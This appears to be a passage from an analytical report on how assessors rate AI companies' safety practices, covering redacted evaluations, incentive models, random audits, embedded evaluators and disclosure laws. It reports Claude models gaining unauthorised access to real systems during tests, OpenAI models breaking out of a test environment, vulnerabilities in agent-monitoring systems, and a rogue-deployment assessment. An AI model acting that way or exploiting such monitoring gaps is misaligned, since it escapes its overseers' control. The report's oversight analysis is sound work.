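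This evidence is missing not at random (MNAR) because Anthropic's decision to redact a finding depended on what the finding showed. A number that reveals a successful method is more useful to a rival than one that reveals a failure.

Redactions can reverse the conclusion a reader draws from the evidence. In an invented example, a reader starts with even odds that a company's progress has sped up, and an evaluator has ten independent findings. Six each double the odds and four each halve them, so the full evidence gives odds of 2⁶/2⁴ = 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The company then redacts four of the six supporting findings because they would help its rivals. The published findings give odds of 2²/2⁴ = 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. The reader can still reach the right answer by accepting the evaluator's verdict, but cannot check it.

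At Anthropic, the published evidence agreed with METR's conclusion. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main published measure, a composite of benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

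The redactions therefore reduced the precision of the public evidence more than they changed its overall direction. They also left readers unable to check METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes that the reasons for crediting AI were redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

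The public record also left out unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the unpublished evidence probably changed the minds of people who already followed the public evidence closely.

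METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split would make a good scorecard indicator because it reflects what a company does rather than what it has written. The missing result does not show whether Anthropic dropped the check for lack of time, to protect a commercial secret or because the answer was unwelcome.

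Evaluators have reasons to hold back criticism. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on such disclosures to decide how far to trust a verdict. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) uses this as one of its main arguments for publishing the evidence as well, because outsiders can otherwise hardly tell a tough evaluator from an overly friendly one.

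### Four companies and a silent exit

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them very hard to shut down.

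METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, but they could not veto the report. Each company could still redact or anonymise its own private information, and according to METR, participants could "exit silently" at any point before they approved any of that information for publication.

A silent exit is worse for readers than an ordinary refusal. When a company doesn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, readers can see the blank and draw conclusions. If a fifth company had joined METR's pilot and left after seeing its private results, the public would not know. The unravelling argument cannot work here because it requires outsiders to know who is silent.

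If the weakest companies left such a study, the published results would look better, as happened when some health plans withdrew their scores, but the study would still appear complete. Nothing indicates that this happened in METR's pilot, although its rules allowed it.

METR also explained that it mentioned a redaction explicitly only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details are missing without a note. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but it described no similar restraint about flattering claims, so these choices probably made the public report somewhat more favorable to the companies than the private ones.

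The pilot is weak evidence about which way any one company's public record is biased, because its conclusion combines public and private evidence from all four companies and METR deliberately avoided the comparisons needed for a scorecard. It does show that a review that doesn't depend on the companies' approval can still be filtered in several ways before it reaches the public.

### Problems that companies had not found

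A company can only disclose, hide or redact what it knows. Companies are themselves unaware of some of the practices that outside assessors can't observe, so even an honest survey answer can be wrong.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests, and disclosed them on July 30, 2026.

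That search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for an outside review had thus improved the company's knowledge of its own record before the reviewer read anything.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

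The wider search is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show how reliable it was. A search with an independent 50% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of all incidents. The four were also unusually alike, since all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. An incident with a different cause might be harder to detect, and the initial scan would have missed any incident that left no sign of internet access in the transcript.

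Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside a second company, OpenAI, and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal AI agents. The findings apply to the system as it was through July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

Monitoring is particularly prone to this kind of error because its failures often leave no record. A company may sincerely report three incidents when there were four, but it is unlikely to overlook incidents that its monitoring caught. Monitoring is therefore more likely to have hidden weaknesses than hidden strengths, even if the company conceals nothing.

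### When companies were asked to disclose more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers evidence in the other direction. Its researchers gathered companies' information themselves in 2023, but in 2024 they began asking companies to submit reports and disclose new information. Stanford CRFM gives the results of the three editions:

| Edition | Average score out of 100 | Contacted companies that agreed to submit a report |
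|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | Not requested |
| 2024 | 58 | 74% |
| 2025 | 41 | 30% |

The Index's average score rose by 21 points in the first year that companies could submit reports. Rishi Bommasani and the Index's other researchers wrote in 2024 that much of this increase came from information companies disclosed during the process. Each developer supplied previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Companies often had information in 2023 that they had not published, so an assessor who took their silence as proof that nothing existed would have been wrong.

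The Index mainly rewards disclosure, so a company can gain a point by revealing an unimpressive fact. The result therefore doesn't show that companies' unseen safety practice was better than their visible practice. It is a reason not to score blanks as zero on indicators of practice, but it has little bearing on delta.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret than the rise. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presents it as a real decline but notes that the researchers had changed the criteria and made several indicators stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney also entered the Index for the first time, averaging 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 50, so adding them accounts for about half of the 17-point fall.

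Changes in engagement explain only part of the rest of the change in scores. All nine companies in both editions prepared their own reports in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the researchers had to collect their information. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, while Anthropic's fell by less than 10 points. Meta submitted a report, but its score still fell from 60 to 31. Part of that fall probably reflects a real change in what Meta published, since it released no technical report for Llama 4, its main model.

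Anthropic's result resembles its early record in the AI Safety Index, where it came first twice without answering the survey. A company that already publishes a lot loses little when it stops cooperating with an assessor. If a company publishes little, asking it questions may be the only way for an assessor to learn what it does.

### Choosing a delta from these cases

In five of these cases, the unpublished evidence shifted the conclusion in a fairly clear direction. The redacted details about Opus 4 and 4.1 made METR slightly more confident in Anthropic. The other four looked worse than the public record had suggested: the withheld examples of Anthropic's monitoring, the evidence on its pace of research, its fourth security incident and the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. If unpublished evidence were equally likely to move a conclusion either way, at least four of five cases would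 be unfavourable about 19% of the time. Luck could therefore explain the result even if the cases were independent, and they may not be, because four of the five concern the same company.

The cases also measure different things. Only the two on monitoring directly concern the quality of a safety practice. The evidence on research speed shows how soon better safeguards may be needed, but not much about whether Anthropic has them. The cases support a negative delta more strongly for monitoring than for safety work in general. They provide no evidence about the security of model weights, where a company might well be better than its publications suggest.

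The reviewers' findings also don't justify a negative delta for Anthropic alone. Suppose unseen practice deserves a seventh of the weight and an assessor gives Anthropic a delta of −1.0 because reviewers found problems there. Anthropic's lead shrinks from 0.38 to 0.24 if OpenAI keeps a delta of zero, but stays at 0.38 if OpenAI also gets −1.0. Adjusting only the score of the company that opened its records would penalise it for doing so, and other companies would learn to keep their records closed.

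Companies probably agree to reviews when they expect a tolerable result. If so, monitoring may be worse at the companies that refuse, and a delta of −1.0 would be too lenient for some of them. But the companies that refuse also tend to have low published scores, which can't drop much further. None of the reviews covered xAI, Mistral or a Chinese company, so the choice of delta is still based only on judgement for more than half of the companies in the AI Safety Index.

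## Do these ratings push companies towards work that is easy to document?

A company that cares about its rating has a reason to do more of the work that earns credit. If this takes staff and money away from safety work that assessors cannot see, the rating can rise while the company becomes less safe. Economists have a standard model of this problem, and evidence from factories and nursing homes supports it. There is little evidence on AI companies, and most of it concerns what they publish rather than what they do.

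### Rewarding only what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. The paper shows that the critics could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly, because when one task is rewarded, spending time on the others means giving up some of that reward.

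Assessors do not pay AI companies, but a good rating can improve a company's reputation. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) said that much the same problems arise when employees work to impress their superiors as when they work to earn a bonus. He also gave the example of BP, whose exploration arm was under pressure to explore more aggressively before the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He thought this pressure had probably contributed to the disaster. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but strict compliance with safety rules is not, and a short delay in repairing a backup system can seem to carry little risk.

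A small model shows how a rating could have this effect. Let v be a company's visible safety work and h its hidden safety work. Each unit of either is worth 1 to the company, for example because it prevents accidents, and the rating adds a reward b for each unit of visible work. Together they cost ½(v² + h² + vh). Because of the last term, doing more of one makes the other more expensive, as it would if the same engineers did both. The company chooses v and h to maximise:

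(1 + b)v + h − ½(v² + h² + vh)

It increases each kind of work until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

v + h/2 = 1 + b

h + v/2 = 1

For rewards between 0 and 1, the solution is v = (2 + 4b)/3 and h = (2 − 2b)/3. The last column of the table shows the total if a unit of hidden work does three times as much for safety as a unit of visible work.

| Reward, b | Visible work | Hidden work | Total | Total if hidden work counts three times |
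|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each extra unit of visible work displaces half a unit of hidden work. The rating therefore makes the company less safe only if a unit of hidden work matters more than twice as much as a unit of visible work. Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward gives the same threshold. If a unit of visible work is worth V to the public and a unit of hidden work is worth H, and the assessor measures visible work exactly, the best reward is V − H/2, which falls to zero when H is twice V.

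The rating also makes visible work a worse guide to hidden work. With no reward, the company does equal amounts of both, so an assessor could correctly estimate hidden work from visible work. With a reward of 1, the same estimate would be 2 units too high. This error can reverse a ranking of companies. Suppose one company ignores the rating (b = 0) and another cares about it a great deal (b = 1). The second does three times as much visible work as the first, but if hidden work counts three times as much per unit as visible work, the first is safer, by 2.67 to 2.00.

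These results depend on how strongly the two kinds of work compete. If a unit of visible work displaced only a quarter of a unit of hidden work, hidden work would have to matter more than four times as much before the rating did harm. A company can reduce the competition by hiring separate people for each. Holmström and Milgrom found that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could have policy staff write its reports while security engineers protect its model weights, although both teams would still need money and senior managers' attention.

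The two kinds of work can also help each other. A company that writes a safety framework has to decide who can stop a release, and engineers who know that outsiders will read their test results may test more carefully. If the last term in the cost is −vh instead of +vh, raising b from 0 to 1 increases visible work from 2 to 3.33 and hidden work, which the rating does not measure, from 2 to 2.67. This effect seems plausible for dangerous capability evaluations, where publishing the results may improve the tests. It is less plausible for the security of model weights, since a longer report does not make a server harder to break into.

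### Evidence from factories and nursing homes

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues, describes an experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories. When the workers received a bonus for each piece, they made more pieces, but the quality fell.

American nursing homes are a closer comparison, because the federal government has published quality scores for them since 2002. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the homes' scores improved on the published measures and worsened on unpublished ones. She found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, so they seem to have moved effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones. In testimony to the US Senate, Lu (2023) compared this to "teaching to the test".

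The report cards also seem to have improved some care. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* cites studies in which homes used physical restraints less and fewer residents were in pain, largely because of steps the homes had taken. In a 2004 survey of 724 administrators, 80% had looked at their first report card, but what they did next depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. These findings are compatible with Lu's, because a home can improve on what the report card measures while getting worse at other things.

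Some of the measured improvement may not have been real, because nursing homes supply many of the figures themselves. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites two studies that found substantial underreporting on at least some measures. AI companies, similarly, write most of the documents that assessors use to grade them.

Lu found that demand for nursing homes became sensitive to the published scores, which gave the homes a strong reason to raise their scores. Few customers are likely to choose an AI model by its developer's safety grade, and a rating that companies mostly ignore can't do much good or harm. In the model above, a reward of only 0.1 reduces hidden work by 10%, from 0.67 to 0.60, and increases total work by 5%.

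### The case for scoring only what companies publish

SaferAI's researchers accept that their scores depend on documents, and argue that scores should be based on them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would score 54% overall.

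The researchers ignored everything outside the frameworks, including system cards and research papers, although SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, had covered all public documents. They explain that a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a paper may describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but an outsider cannot tell whether it still does this if its current framework does not mention the practice. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting every document could favour larger companies.

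Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies with strong internal practices but sparse documentation. They say they chose criteria for practices that companies should document publicly. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but in their view frameworks are meant to create this kind of accountability.

This is a good argument if the purpose of the rating is accountability. Employees, customers and regulators cannot hold a company to a plan they have never seen. California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, which can be enforced only if the commitment is in writing. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, gives a similar reason for rating how open companies are about their whistleblowing systems: "We can only assess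 a company's system once it is public."

The rule is also the same for every company, and nobody has to trust an assessor's private impressions. A company that thinks its score is too low can publish more, as the White House study also argued, although publishing more about security is harder.

The argument does not make a framework score a good measure of safety, because the study checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could earn credit for defining danger thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It could also break its commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

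Wording can affect the rankings too. Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers attribute the difference partly to Google DeepMind's use of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company could raise its score by replacing "may" with "will", without doing any more safety work, though the firmer promise would be easier to enforce against it.

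SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and disclosed this in the study. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's help may have improved G42's plans, or it may have taught the company what scores well under SaferAI's criteria. Readers cannot tell which of these happened from a score based only on the document.

### The cost of admitting failures

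A rating that rewards publication can still discourage companies from publishing bad news. Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents. One monitors its models well, finds eight of its incidents and reports all eight. The other finds two and reports both. An assessor who counts reported incidents will rate the second company as safer, and the first will have less reason to keep looking for incidents.

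The 2026 AI Safety Index contains a mild example. OpenAI was the only company to disclose that external testing had finished only after broad internal use, and the only one that the Future of Life Institute advised to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Other companies may have the same problem but not have disclosed it. However, OpenAI still led in risk assessment despite the admission, and the reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for being open about its model's misaligned tendencies.

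Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which METR later reviewed, drew a more mixed reaction. In it, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where about 133 million exchanges took place. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off logging.

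Anthropic then had an AI model search the transcripts, which flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low" because it had overlooked these platforms.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) put the disclosure in its headline. The article also reported the reassuring search results and noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Readers therefore learned of a serious gap in Anthropic's safeguards but not whether its competitors had similar gaps.

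In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked Anthropic for revealing alarming information that it "did not have to disclose". His view of the company improved slightly because he had expected mistakes at least as bad. But he also used the company's admissions against its arguments. Anthropic claimed that its monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model, and he replied that the company had not noticed its models hacking into real systems during tests until it searched its old records.

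Anthropic had disclosed those hacking incidents two weeks earlier in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which encouraged other AI developers to search their own records. The Associated Press covered the disclosure the next day in Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that Anthropic had "failed to fully answer", including whether these were the only incidents. That was a fair question, since Anthropic later found a fourth. But a company that had never searched its records would have had no incidents for Congress to ask about.

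One company's admission of a problem can also lead another to look for the same problem. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic searched its records because of events at OpenAI, which had disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment.

These disclosures came too late to affect the Summer 2026 grades, but the Index's structure gives a rough idea of how such an admission could affect a company's grade. Internal monitoring is one of four indicators in its domain, and incident reporting is one of ten. If the indicators within each domain have equal weight, a company that lost one grade point on monitoring by admitting a failure would need to gain 2.5 points on incident reporting to offset the loss, which it could have avoided by keeping quiet.

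Precise promises carry a similar risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. xAI may have removed the thresholds for other reasons, but the change made it harder to show that the company had exceeded its own limits.

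### Did companies change after a rating?

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. There is little evidence that AI safety ratings have had this effect. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and said that rising participation showed that companies cared. The article gives no example of a decision that changed. Answering a survey is also a form of disclosure, so higher participation doesn't show that companies work differently.

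Whistleblowing policies are the best-documented case. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began a campaign for companies to publish theirs. Its appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, cited the Index's finding that several had not. In December Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that OpenAI had updated its policy, following similar steps by Anthropic.

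The Index may have contributed to this, but the campaign and new laws may have too. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. Pressure did not work on every company. The Information reports that one, which it does not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

It is also unclear how much changed inside Anthropic. The company probably had a policy before it published one, and the published document leaves other kinds of misconduct to policies that were still private. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise to monitor and review how well staff follow the policy, but did not know what the company would measure. It warned that "policies are statements – not action" and asked companies to track how many reports they receive and how often staff suffer retaliation. Publishing the policy may still affect practice,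 since many employees, according to AIWI, do not know their company has a reporting system until it is too late.

Safety frameworks are weaker evidence that ratings influence companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks before the Summer 2026 Index, but the institute linked this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. In the same edition, it reported that all of them except xAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Years of public ratings did not prevent this, although the companies might have gone further without them.

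The Index's treatment of military work allows a crude test of whether companies work to its list of indicators. The Index had no indicator for military work in 2025, so companies working to the list might have become less careful about it that year. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did abandon earlier bans on military work, but this shift began in 2024, while the indicator was still in use, and defence contracts are a much stronger motive than a grade.

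A better test would compare how rated and unrated practices changed after a rating began. Lu could do this for nursing homes because she had data on quality that the report cards left out. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable data on their unrated practices, so a rising score is hard to interpret. When Meta's score rose in Summer 2026, its safety work may have improved, or the company may have described much the same work in more detail.

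## How could assessors see more of what companies do?

An assessor can learn more from a small random sample of a company's hidden practices than from a larger set that the company picks. Drawing such a sample requires access that few AI companies give. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and new laws in the United States and Europe send some unpublished information to regulators. Much of what these evaluators and regulators see doesn't reach the public in a form that assessors could use in a scorecard.

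### Checking a random sample

In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, published a method for dealing with people who do not answer a postal survey. Interviews cost much more than posted questionnaires, so they proposed posting questionnaires to everyone and interviewing a random sample of those who did not reply.

Suppose 60 of 100 companies answer a survey and score 2.5 on average. Interviewers visit 10 of the 40 silent companies, chosen at random, and find an average of 1.5. Those 10 stand for all 40, so the estimate for the whole group is:

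0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.1

Averaging the 70 scores directly would give 2.36, because the silent companies would get too little weight. The method requires no assumption about why companies were silent, so it works even if their answers are missing not at random (MNAR). However, it requires all 10 to cooperate.

An assessor could use the same method on a single company. Suppose 20 indicators are hidden, and an auditor with access to the company scores 5 of them, chosen at random. If N is the number of hidden indicators, n the number checked and S the standard deviation of the hidden scores, the standard error of the estimated average is:

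S × √[(1 − n/N)/n]

With S = 1, this is √[(1 − 5/20)/5] = 0.39. If the hidden indicators carry 20% of the weight, they add 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.08 to the uncertainty of the composite score. That gives a 95% interval about 0.30 wide, compared with a worst-case range of 0.86 if nobody checks anything. An auditor who had to estimate S from the same five scores would need an interval about 0.43 wide.

| Hidden indicators checked, out of 20 | Standard error of the composite | Width of 95% interval |
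|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

These figures hold only if the assessor draws the sample. If the hidden scores follow a bell curve and the company shows its best five, their average will be about 1.2 points too high, which makes the composite 0.24 too high. Showing its best ten would still make the composite 0.15 too high, about twice the standard error from five random checks. The best scores would also be close together, so the assessor would see little variation and might report a small margin of error.

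A company could get a similar result by refusing some of the checks. If it blocks one of the five, the auditor can give that indicator the lowest and then the highest grade, which widens the range by 0.17. The auditor should also publish the refusal so that readers can draw their own conclusions.

Random checks would also weaken the incentive to neglect hidden work. In the earlier model of visible and hidden safety work, a reward of 0.5 for visible work alone raised visible work to 1.33 units and cut hidden work to 0.33. If the assessor applies the average score from the random checks to all the hidden indicators, a company that cares about its expected score gains as much from improving a hidden practice as from improving a visible one, so it would do 1.0 unit of each.

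However, the auditor can only draw from a list, so the draw will miss any practice that nobody thought to include and any failed test that the company left out of its records. The company must also agree in advance to let the auditor examine whatever is drawn.

### What a full audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would come close to meeting these conditions. Auditors would verify what companies say about safety and security, using non-public information such as training processes, governance records, staff interviews and figures on how the company divides its computing power. They would set their own criteria rather than check only what the company had selected. Information security is one of the four kinds of risk the audits would cover, so they could fill the largest known gap in the AI Safety Index.

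The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence readers can have in the findings. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, rather than reaching conclusions mainly about a particular system.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. For the leading developers, they recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal, which gives auditors more access and relies less on companies' statements. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible yet. A random sample taken at the lower levels would therefore depend on the company being honest about what exists to be sampled.

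Even under this plan, only boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full reports. Outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have a professional interest in more auditing. But the paper also proposes a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

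### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company wants evaluators to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

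According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

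Those terms are narrower than the ones for METR's study of research speed, which came out three weeks after the announcement. For that study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

A British parliamentary committee has since asked about those redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, citing the same commercial concerns. White called the resulting difficulty in verifying METR's work a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

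OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access in September. On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised.

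In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the people who take part. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, says it will place six people inside OpenAI for four months.

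| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to in-house risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
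| Other limits on publication | No veto | No results on models used only internally | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether redactions were justified | Whether they affected its conclusions | How they affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves the same gap in public knowledge as the AI Safety Index's indicator on dangerous capability evaluations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but only OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, will learn the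 results.

Apollo's rule on conversations could also bias its reports. OpenAI has more reason to confirm an employee's favourable remark than an unfavourable one, so the missing remarks may not be missing at random (MNAR). Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, so readers at least know there is a gap.

None of these agreements provides for a random sample. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest, because METR's researchers can look around much as employees do. At OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities, but only within one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its findings may not apply to other runs. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. An assessor could use such a record to distinguish evidence the company withheld from evidence nobody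 requested.

Goodfire's work is less useful for a scorecard. The company will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

### What the law makes companies report

Voluntary agreements cover only the companies that sign them. Laws can cover the others, but the most useful information they require often goes only to regulators.

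| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the public can read | What regulators receive privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 1, 2026 | Safety frameworks, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Safety frameworks | Incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
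| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but supports binding duties that began in August 2025 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full frameworks, model reports and serious incident reports |

SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a threshold of computing power. They must publish frameworks that describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models. This gives assessors some text on security to grade, although the companies write it themselves. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

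The summaries of internal risk go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information on incidents. The report could help assessors judge whether safety across the industry is better or worse than it looks, but it could not correct a ranking of companies, because nobody could tell which company was responsible for which incident.

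The definition of an incident also matters. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The EU code is broader and asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

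Regulators could help assessors without publishing any secrets by confirming, for each company, whether every required report arrived on time and covered every required topic. Assessors could then give different scores to companies that met their reporting duties and those that did not, even without reading the reports.

### Objections to closer access

Every outsider with access to a company's secrets is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had had two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

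Keeping the evidence on the company's own computers reduces this risk, which is one advantage of the laptops Anthropic provides. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material only on site and to only part of the audit team. A random check needs little such material anyway. An auditor can confirm that a company requires two people to approve access to its model weights without taking a description of the system off site.

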